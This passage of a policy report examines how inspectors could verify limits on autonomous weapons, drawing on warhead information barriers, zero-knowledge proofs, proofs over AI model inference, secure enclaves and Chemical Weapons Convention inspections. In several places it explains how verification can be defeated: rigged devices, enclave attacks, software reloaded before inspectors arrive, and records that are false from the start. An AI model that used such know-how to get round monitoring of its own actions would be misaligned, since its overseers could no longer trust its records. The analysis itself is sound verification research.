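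The host has to check that an information barrier leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to check that it does not give false answers, which they call authentication. Each side would like to examine the device last. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would want to search it for a hidden memory or transmitter, using methods it would not disclose. The IAEA would then have to check that the host had not altered it. Mayhew adds that a dissatisfied host might not explain its objection or even return the equipment.

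A device supplied by the host is no better, because the inspectors can't be sure its result is real. Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s saw a green light and had to take it as proof that weapon components were real. One of them said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

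One answer is to build the equipment jointly. The Trilateral partners agreed that all three would design, build, test and authenticate it together, and Britain and Norway worked this way on a small scale. But two teams can agree on a circuit diagram without knowing what is inside the chips they buy. Nobody could have checked all the hardware and software in an American prototype from the Trilateral period, which needed five computers, or in a later version, which ran on Windows XP.

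Inspectors can also use random selection to check equipment supplied by the host. A UK government (2012) presentation describes a 2010 exercise, with the roles reversed, in which the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. Suppose the host delivers ten copies of a device, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use that copy and find nothing wrong with the others. If it has rigged two or more, the inspectors will open at least one of them. They have to choose before the measurement, because no host would let them take home a device that has held warhead data. They also have to be able to recognise a rigged copy, which is hard with a modern chip containing billions of transistors.

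#### Chips from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser propose using the 6502, a processor from early home computers that is simple enough to check completely. It has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them from photographs. The chip has too little capacity to hide much, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for a warhead inspection forty years later.

To test the idea, Kütt and Glaser connected an Apple IIe computer to a standard gamma-ray detector. The computer recorded 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorted them by energy into 12 groups and compared these with a template. For each group, it squared the difference between the object's count and the template's, then divided by the template's count. It added the results to get a score. In a simplified example with three groups, the template counts are 400, 250 and 100. An object with counts of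 420, 240 and 100 scores 1.0 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4, which random variation could easily explain. An object with counts of 400, 250 and 160 scores 36, and the light turns red.

The real test object was a cobalt source, and the false one was the same source with a weak caesium source added. In 150 measurements of each, the two objects' scores were clearly separate. The software took up about 4,000 bytes, and Princeton Engineering says the design costs about $250.

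A host could still tamper with parts of the device other than the processor, such as the detector or the power supply, or fit a modern chip in a case that looks like a 6502. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with X-ray microscopes, and perhaps storing the program and the template on punched cards. They present the device as a proof of concept. They write that after thirty years of work, nobody has demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would trust.

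### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the equipment never records the secret. They took the idea from the zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors, as in an X-ray. The owner privately preloads the detectors with the exact complement of the expected picture, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same final count.

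The table gives a simplified case with three detectors. Both sides know that each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the beam.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons passing through the reference warhead | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| Owner's secret preload | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Total with a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons passing through a fake | 300 | 600 | 450 |
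| Total with the fake | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

An inspector who sees three counts of about 1,000 learns nothing about the warhead, because the detectors would record the same counts with nothing in the beam. With the fake, detector B's count is 100 too low. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is usually around 32, the square root of 1,000, so a gap of 100 is suspicious.

The inspector must also learn nothing from the random variation in the totals. If the owner could preload exactly 700 counts in detector A and 300 in detector B, all the variation would come from the neutrons passing through the warhead. It would be about 17 counts for A and 26 for B, and an inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out that the warhead measurements were 300 and 700. The preloads must therefore vary randomly in the same way as the measurements, so that each total always varies as a count of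 1,000 should.

A cheating owner could prepare a preload that matches the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly assign the preloaded sets to objects after the owner has presented them. At least one set goes with a reference warhead that the inspectors trust, perhaps because they chose it from a deployed missile. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates that the owner's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the probability that a mismatch goes unnoticed. With ten objects and a β of 10%, this is 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to less than 1%.

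The same team built a small version. Its detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid, and a fast neutron could turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics, so neither side can hide a program in them. A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood stood in for the warhead. When the object matched the reference, the counts in all seven detectors stayed close to the expected 1,191 bubbles. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced obvious differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would want to repeat the test.

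The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The method's protection of secret data also depends on the owner's honesty, because the counts for a fake show where it differs from the real item. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating. But an honest owner who makes a mistake in the preload would also reveal information.

Researchers are still looking for ways to collect less data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, a 2026 paper on template inspection, proposes recording only two kinds of neutron count, one at energies where a particular isotope absorbs neutrons strongly and one at energies where it does not. The equipment would never record a full spectrum, so the owner would not have to prove that the spectrum contained nothing sensitive.

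### Sealed declarations and warhead passports

Other researchers have applied cryptography to states' declarations. In Philippe, Glaser and Felten's sealed declaration, a state lodges one hash for all its nuclear sites and opens entries one at a time. The scheme follows earlier proposals of this kind, including one that the physicist Richard Garwin made in 1990 for NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, according to Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

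The Warhead Passport scheme records each event in a warhead's life in a sealed entry. The entry includes the time, place, operation and people responsible, along with the hash of the previous entry. The owner sends the other side only a hash of the entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the event followed the treaty's rules.

A toy example shows how such proofs can work. A console's secret is the number 7, and its public number is 13, the remainder when 2 to the power 7 is divided by 23. To prove it has the secret, the console picks a random number, 4, and sends 2 to the power 4, which is 16. The inspector replies with a random challenge, 3. The console multiplies its secret by the challenge, adds its random number to get 25, and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3. (It uses 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 23 repeat every 11 steps.) The inspector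 raises 2 to the power of this response, which gives 8, and checks that 16 times 13 to the power of the challenge also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23.

The random number hides the secret in the console's answer. A console without the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but that challenge would come up only once in 11 attempts on average. In practice, the numbers are so long that guessing is hopeless and nobody can work out the secret from the public number.

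Perry and Zhukov use a more general type of proof, which works for any calculation that engineers can write as a list of arithmetic conditions. Their treaty rules and hash functions produce about 23 million conditions for each entry. In one example, a rail journey must take between 72 and 80 hours, and the owner can prove that the arrival time fits without revealing either city. If a blizzard delays the train beyond 80 hours, the owner cannot produce the proof and must mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay.

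Preparing each proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server. The proof is 384 bytes long, and the other side can check it in about 23 milliseconds. A state with 10,000 events a day, the volume Perry and Zhukov use to estimate storage, would therefore need about 260 servers running all the time. The recipient would have to store only about 22 gigabytes over thirty years. Much of the computation comes from using both an American and a Russian hash function, neither of which suits this type of proof. Newer functions need less than a hundredth as many conditions, but both governments would have to trust them.

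### A yes-or-no answer about an attack

An information barrier for attacks would read a sealed engagement record instead of a gamma-ray spectrum. The state would load the record into a sealed computer that both sides had built, and the computer would display only "human authorisation present: yes" or "no". For the attack on target 14, the computer would check the messages' signatures, order and expiry time, as the checkpoint did, and would also check that the commander and the operator had used different keys. The inspectors would not learn which console fired or how long the crew took.

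The inspectors would also have to enter the hash filed for that attack, and the computer would recompute the hash from the record to check that the two match. Otherwise the state could present the same flawless record for 300 different attacks.

A very simple processor might be enough. Checking a common type of signature takes about 17 multiplications of 600-digit numbers. A 6502 processor has no multiplication instruction and would probably need 10 to 15 seconds for each, or around four minutes per signature. Hashing a single minute of video, however, could take it half a day. If the state had hashed the messages and the video separately, as in the layered records that Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe, the processor could check the few hundred bytes of messages and ignore the video.

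If the sides could not agree on a single computer, they could use several. For data centres, MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes repeating calculations on several different trusted machines, with no outside connections and with memory wipes to limit leaks. An attack record could also be checked this way, on one computer built by the state, one built by a rival and one from a neutral country. If the results differed, the inspectors would know that at least one computer was faulty or rigged. But the state would have to guard all three against leaks, and would probably insist on keeping them afterwards.

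A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed computer. The state would prove from its own facilities that the record matching a lodged hash satisfied the rules, so no jointly built device would handle the record. The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that such proofs are ready for cases with small amounts of confidential data, and the messages from one attack certainly qualify. If each proof took as long as one for a Warhead Passport, an army making 500 attacks a day would need about 13 servers. The inspectorate could then check every declared attack instead of a sample.

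A yes-or-no answer would still show only whether the records satisfy the rule. A "yes" would mean that the right keys had signed the right messages in the right order, which a program can arrange. An inspector who opens a full record may notice that an operator's hands never move, or that the same cloud appears in two videos. A yes-or-no answer would hide such details, so the inspectorate would probably still want to open some records in full.

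### Confidential computing and proofs about programs

Some limits concern what the software did, and verifying them would require checking far more data than a few signed messages. In confidential computing, an agreed program checks such data inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. A state could load its recognition software and the images from an attack into the enclave, and the inspectorate could supply a program to report whether the software had accepted a forbidden class of target.

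This method takes the least computing time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the protection added less than 5% to the cost of computing. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. However, the participants could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed the attestation report. The outside auditors accepted this, but a rival state would not accept a report signed by a defence ministry's own services. Attacks on enclaves, such as TEE.fail, give it another reason to refuse.

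Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a trusted processor, but they take a lot of computation for large programs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens would take more than four hours. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. Its version handles up to 16,000 tokens and rounds the numbers in the model's main multiplications to integers. A drone's recognition network is usually much smaller than a language model, and inspectors would need proofs only for the few images just before an attack. The computing time may therefore be acceptable, although no test on a weapon seems to have been published.

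Such a proof could help verify a limit on types of target, which is hard to check from commands. The state would prove that the network with a particular hash had labelled the object a tank, without showing the image or the network's weights. It could not prove that the object was a tank, or that the image came from the drone's camera.

According to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design, Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption in early 2026 but kept the algorithm secret. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which let readers check that Google had such an algorithm without seeing it.

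A state might also want to prove that its program could never break a rule. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a method for proving that a secret system satisfies a rule about the order of events, such as "no release before an approval". This would suit a checkpoint whose code the state wants to hide. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system, so inspectors would still need attestation to connect the model with the device in the drone.

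Longer decisions are harder to cover with a proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses an AI that assesses whether an employee is fit for duty and proves its conclusion to the employer without revealing the medical records. Ideally the proof would also be short, but earlier research found limits on short proofs for calculations that consult an outside source, even when nothing has to stay secret. An operator is such a source. A proof can show that the program received the operator's approval and acted on it, but not how the operator reached the decision.

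### Questions that leak

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals little. Suppose inspectors may ask whether a crew took longer than a chosen number of seconds to fire, and the true time is between 0 and 63 seconds. If they ask about 31 seconds, then about 15 or 47, and keep halving the range, they will know the time to the second after six questions. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in the treaty and limit each record to one set of answers. Chemical weapons inspectors sometimes restrict what their instruments can report for a similar reason.

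The rule itself can also reveal secrets. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* warns that if a published rule is specific enough to fit only one system, anyone can reconstruct the system from it, however good the cryptography. A rule that a drone must stop searching 4.7 kilometres from its launch point might reveal the range of its radio. A round number that applied to every state's drones would reveal less.

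Revealing one entry in a record can expose the entries next to it. In the Warhead Passport, if an entry shows that a warhead was under repair in Texas and also reveals the link to the previous entry, the other side can infer where the warhead was before the repair. Perry and Zhukov add that satellite pictures might help a rival guess which entries belong together. When the records are of attacks, the arrival times of proofs alone could reveal an offensive, so the state should send the proofs in fixed daily batches padded with dummy entries.

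*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a general requirement called filterability. An inspected state should be able to verify what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed, and experts should test how much secret information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole verification system could withstand a state determined to extract secrets. Better AI makes the problem harder, because a state has to consider what rivals may infer from stored answers with future AI systems.

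### A warhead's radiation and a weapon's log

These methods keep data secret while they are checked against a rule, but inspectors also need a reason to believe that the data are true. Warhead inspectors can rely on physics. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at the same energies whoever owns it, and a state that wants to imitate a warhead's radiation and density needs suitable materials in the right arrangement. A log, however, contains whatever the owner's machines wrote, so even a perfect information barrier would pass a log that was false from the start.

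Warheads also stay the same for years, so inspectors can repeat a doubtful measurement from another angle or with a better instrument, which they cannot do with an attack.

The Warhead Passport is a closer comparison because it also relies on the owner's records. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have good reasons to keep accurate warhead databases. A false entry could cause a state to lose track of a nuclear weapon, and rival intelligence services might notice the discrepancy. Neither reason applies strongly to an attack log. An army needs to know how many missiles it has left and whether it hit the target, but it can fight just as well if the log names the wrong approving officer. Rival intelligence services would also struggle to notice the false entry, because satellites can photograph a warhead convoy but not an officer pressing a button.

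The initialisation problem also has a better solution for warheads than for autonomous systems. Inspectors can choose a reference warhead from a missile on duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy. They could similarly take a drone from a front-line unit as a reference for hardware and software, but they could not obtain a reference for a genuine human decision.

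## Inspecting sensitive sites: the Chemical Weapons Convention

A warhead inspector examines one closed container, but inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, enter working factories and sometimes military bases, where most of what they could see is lawful and much of it is secret. They also face the closest equivalent in arms control to a drone with two software settings, because the same plant can often make a permitted product or a forbidden one. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint-pen ink, but it is also a raw material for mustard gas. The treaty distinguishes the two uses by purpose, which inspectors have to infer from quantities, equipment and records.

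### Declarations and routine inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its members must declare their relevant chemicals and facilities each year, covering past activities and plans for the coming year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Inspectors also visit plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since many of these plants could switch to making forbidden chemicals. The table shows the industry inspections of 2025, using figures from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

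| Type of facility | Example of a chemical | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

These 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

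Suppose a plant bought 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year, used 460 tonnes to make ink and has 25 tonnes left in its tanks. Inspectors would ask about the missing 15 tonnes. A leak or a bookkeeping error might explain the gap, and samples from the pipes could show whether the plant had made anything else.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could require similar declarations for permanent control centres and weapons depots. A state would declare the consoles, operators and weapons at each site, and inspectors would compare the figures with what they found. If a centre with four consoles had reported 900 separately ordered attacks in ten hours, operators at each console would have had to order an attack every 2 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the state would need to explain that rate. A crew working from a van would be much harder to declare, and routine inspections would probably miss it.

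### The timetable of a challenge inspection

A member state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The request must specify the site, the suspected violation and the information that led to the suspicion. The requesting state can send an observer, but the inspection team cannot include nationals of the requesting or inspected state.

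The rules leave time to negotiate which area the inspectors may enter. The table shows the latest permitted times for an undeclared site if the OPCW gives the minimum notice and the two sides disagree about the perimeter.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect |
| 12 | The team arrives in the country |
| 24 | The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
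| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter that the state has proposed |
| 120 | The state lets the team into the site |

The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. At many declared facilities the team can enter much sooner, within 39 hours of the notice. While the inspectors wait outside, they can take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private passenger cars.

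That exemption matters little for a chemical reactor, which is too big to take out in a car. But at a drone unit, the forbidden item could be a program on a memory card in someone's pocket, or the owner could send it elsewhere over a network. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow searches for memory cards, but soldiers would be unlikely to accept inspectors reading their phones.

### What the host may cover

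Managed access begins once the team is allowed inside. The host may take measures needed to protect national security, but it must allow "the greatest degree of access" and may not use them to hide a violation. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

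If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way. Suppose a cover hides a large machine that the inspectors think could be a chemical reactor. The host could lift one corner to show an electronics rack with no pipes, or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway. Either would show the inspectors that the machine is not a reactor without revealing what the electronics do.

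A drone control centre could use the same measures, but its computers would need different treatment because the inspectors need to know what those computers do. At a chemical plant, the computers are often irrelevant to the inspectors' question, so logging them off may hide little that the inspectors need.

| Treaty measure | Use at a control centre | What inspectors could still check |
|---|---|---|
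| Remove papers | Put away mission orders and target lists | Duty rosters with coded names |
| Cover displays | Hide maps, live video and radio settings | Firing controls and readers for operators' tokens |
| Log off computers | Disconnect consoles from the live network | A practice attack on an isolated console |
| Select at random | Let inspectors choose consoles and drones | Whether the chosen ones match the declaration |
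| Admit one inspector | Keep the rest of the team out of the operations room | The number of consoles and operators |

If three of a centre's 30 consoles contain a program that approves attacks automatically, inspectors who choose ten at random have a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. They would have to take control of the chosen consoles immediately, because a technician could remove the program while the two sides discussed the practice attack. They would also have to recognise the program, which might stay inactive during the demonstration.

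A state that refused to show its target-recognition software could instead offer a trial of the stop order or sealed records of past attacks, with the inspectors choosing which records to see. Inspectors should be able to reject a substitute that leaves their question unanswered. A successful trial of the stop order, for instance, would not show that a person had approved last week's attacks. The chemical treaty leaves some of these choices to the host, including whether to lift part of a cover. Dissatisfied inspectors can describe the host's cooperation in their report, but they cannot remove the cover themselves.

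### An instrument that reports only listed chemicals

The catalysts and impurities in a chemical sample may show a competitor how a plant makes a lawful product. The treaty therefore lets the host restrict analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present.

Inspectors can do this with a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its compounds, breaks each compound into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. The pattern of masses helps to identify the compound. In the instrument's "blinded" mode, the software acts as an information barrier by comparing each pattern with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals and displaying only the matches. If a sample contains 40 compounds and two are in the library, the inspectors see only those two names.

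Inspectors can miss a poison that is not in their instrument's library. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. But epibatidine is not on the convention's schedules, so an instrument restricted to scheduled chemicals would not report it.

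#### A restricted log reader

A log reader for drones could work similarly. Inspectors would connect it to a control centre's records, and it would show only treaty breaches and the totals needed to interpret them. It might display 312 weapon releases, 311 with a valid earlier order and one without, and two missing entries. It would hide times, positions, names and the reasons for each attack. The state would then have to explain the release without a valid order and the two missing entries, perhaps by opening only the relevant records.

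The reader could not rely on a library of forbidden programs, because programs are easier to disguise than chemicals. Sarin breaks into much the same fragments whoever makes it, but a programmer can give an autonomous targeting program a new hash by changing one irrelevant character. The reader should instead compare software with a list of approved versions and report anything not on it. This would also flag innocent changes, such as an urgent repair to the radio software, so the inspectors would need a way to resolve false alarms.

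The instrument would also have to read the original records, because the host could omit attacks from a copy. Chemical sampling has the same problem if the host chooses where to take the sample, so inspectors need some control over the source as well as the instrument.

### Confidentiality after the inspection

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex is as legally binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors must not seek information that clearly has no bearing on the suspected violation, and must not keep irrelevant material they collect by accident. The inspected state can review a draft of the final report and identify confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW decides whether to make the requested changes, so the state cannot delete an embarrassing finding on its own. Detailed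 information about the suspected violation stays in a protected appendix at the OPCW.

In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general described a confidentiality policy that requires enough disclosure to demonstrate compliance while protecting what states provide. Protecting this information depends on computer security as well as trustworthy staff. Between its October 2025 and March 2026 council sessions, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign.

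An inspectorate holding logs from several armies would probably attract even more attacks. It could reduce the risk by reading the logs at the host state's site and taking away only the reader's short report. But if the host state later disputed the result, the inspectorate would have to return to the site to analyse the logs again. It might leave a sealed copy of the logs with the host state and keep the copy's hash, so that it could later check that the copy had not been changed.

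### What states have held back

States that accept inspections may still reserve a right to refuse them. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a US law, allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security interests. The treaty gives no state such a veto over a challenge inspection. Even if no president ever uses the US veto, another government can cite it when refusing inspectors.

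The United States also prohibits sending samples taken on its territory abroad for analysis. Its agencies proposed domestic rules for taking samples in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). The export ban protects trade and military secrets, but it weakens the kind of independent check that helped establish the use of sarin in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. According to Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, the OPCW's laboratory in The Hague divided the samples and sent them to two other laboratories, whose results agreed.

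Inspectors could similarly make two identical copies of a drone's memory and send them to laboratories in different countries. The copies would contain the whole program, including parts unrelated to the suspected violation, so armies would have more reason to object than they do to exporting a few drops of waste water. If no copies could leave the country, foreign specialists would have to work at the site with equipment that both sides trusted.

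No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, none did in the treaty's first five years, although the United States had accused Iran of violations. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as uncharted territory. Uzumcu recalled that continued allegations in Syria should normally have led to a challenge inspection, but that no member was willing to ask for one.

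The OPCW has practised responding to inspection requests. In one exercise, launched without warning at its headquarters to test its procedures, Australia requested an inspection of Thailand (OPCW, 2011). The lack of real requests is therefore probably more a political problem than a technical one. A government that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accusation will have helped the accused state. UNIDIR (2023), a United Nations research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled various lesser failures through informal clarification, technical assistance and similar means.

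The staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cannot open a challenge inspection themselves. When allegations arose that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war, the director-general said that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues compared verification measures in 31 arms control agreements and concluded that how much access inspectors get and how inspections begin deserve priority. For autonomous weapons, letting an inspectorate choose some sites at random every year would be safer than depending on governments to accuse one another.

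### Weapons that Syria did not declare

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile but could not confirm that the declaration was complete. By March 2026 it had identified 26 issues in Syria's declarations and resolved only seven. More than 100 other locations might have been involved in the programme.

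Inspectors found some of the missing weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. The new government helped them visit sites and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. In June Syria declared the newly found munitions, another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, a senior UN official said in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

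In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November, its inspectors identified more equipment that may have belonged to the programme. The search may never be complete, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a fully accurate declaration is possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

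Inspectors had therefore given other states good reason to doubt Syria's declaration, but they had not found these weapons while Assad was in power. This was a serious failure. Still, the doubts gave governments a reason to keep the case open for more than ten years, and the OPCW had a list of questions ready when access improved.

Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025 experts from the former programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit, and the OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to protect the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders,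 whereas a deleted program leaves no scrap to inspect.

### What inspectors could find five days later

Suppose a state receives notice of a challenge inspection at a base with 200 drones, all running forbidden software. If reloading one drone takes five minutes, ten technicians could restore the approved program on all 200 in 1 hour 40 minutes. They could finish more than ten hours before the inspection team reached the country, and the state could keep the team outside the base for another 108 hours. Even the faster timetable for declared sites would leave plenty of time to reload the drones.

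Clearing a chemical plant is harder because chemicals get into soil, concrete and pipes. Samples inspectors took at a Syrian site in November 2025, almost a year after the old government fell, contained indicators of nerve agents. Chemical evidence can also survive on a battlefield. On three visits at Ukraine's request, the OPCW confirmed that battlefield samples contained the riot-control agent CS, though this did not by itself establish who had used it.

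Deleted software sometimes leaves traces too, because ordinary deletion often removes only a file's entry from an index. Specialists can recover the contents until the computer writes over them. But an owner who expects inspectors can overwrite the memory, replace the memory chip or, if the memory was encrypted, destroy every copy of the key. A wiped console would not prove cheating, because armies have good security reasons to wipe equipment.

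Inspectors would have more success with evidence that the unit could not alter on its own, such as a protected record of software updates or hashes already deposited abroad. Unless these measures were in place before the inspection was announced, inspectors might find only approved software and a recently cleaned workshop.

Military records can still help investigators years after an attack. In January 2026 the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October 2016. Its investigators had access to documents from the new Syrian authorities. In other cases they have asked for military logs and flight records. Similar records might show which drone unit carried out an attack, even if the unit's software had changed many times since.

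People may be even better sources. The tip about the 75 cylinders came from experts who had worked on the old programme, and a state developing autonomous weapons on a large scale will need engineers, test crews and suppliers who know what they built. Inspectors could use interviews and purchase records to uncover such a programme even after technicians had wiped the drones. They would be less likely to detect a single unit whose commander asked one trusted technician to switch off "approval required" for a night.

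## Why states keep military networks closed

Almost every method described so far requires an army to let outsiders read something from its weapons, control centres or archives. Armies dislike this even when the outsider is an ally. Some of their reasons would apply to any treaty on autonomous weapons, while others are more about politics than secrecy.

### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own government attack. This risk would help explain why rivals don't agree to stop arms races, which are expensive enough that both sides should gain by stopping. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors.

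In one model of arms control, one state could arm secretly while another watches it. The watching state can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons, all of which the model treats as costly conflict. An agreement has to meet two requirements, transparency and security. Transparency means that cheating is likely enough to be caught that it isn't worthwhile. Security means that the watching state doesn't learn so much that it would rather break the agreement and use the information.

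An example with invented payoffs shows how the two can conflict. State B owns drones and state A inspects them. Trying to build a secret autonomous force lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 20% chance of success, which is worth 25. If the attempt fails and A detects it, B loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10. With a detection chance of p, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × p × 10 − 1, or 4 − 8p. B no longer expects to gain from cheating once p reaches 50%.

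The agreement is also worth 10 to A. A's own satellites and spies already give it a 20% chance of detecting cheating, and at that level an attack on B would be worth 4. Each further ten percentage points requires more access to B's bases, which raises the value of an attack by 1 if the inspectors see few other secrets, or by 3 if they see many.

| Chance of detection | B's gain from cheating | A's gain from attacking, few secrets exposed | A's gain from attacking, many secrets exposed |
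|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 5 | 7 |
| 60% | −0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | −3.2 | 11 | 25 |

If few secrets are exposed, any chance of detection from 50% to 80% works, because state B has no reason to cheat and state A gains no more than 10 by attacking. If many are exposed, no level of access works for both states, because A prefers to attack once the chance of detection passes 40%, but B keeps cheating until it reaches 50%.

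The published model adds repeated bargaining and lets A offer B better terms as a reward for complying, but its result has the same form. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of openness is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If openness never helped an attacker, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was, because B could open up until cheating became hopeless.

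They can also do without inspections if A can see enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could report on it.

In the basic model, A never wrongly suspects B. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises. Lost records, jammed links and faulty clocks would produce many false alarms about drone attacks, so an agreement on drones would probably be harder to sustain than in the basic model.

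#### Secrets kept in the same place

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's strongest case. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

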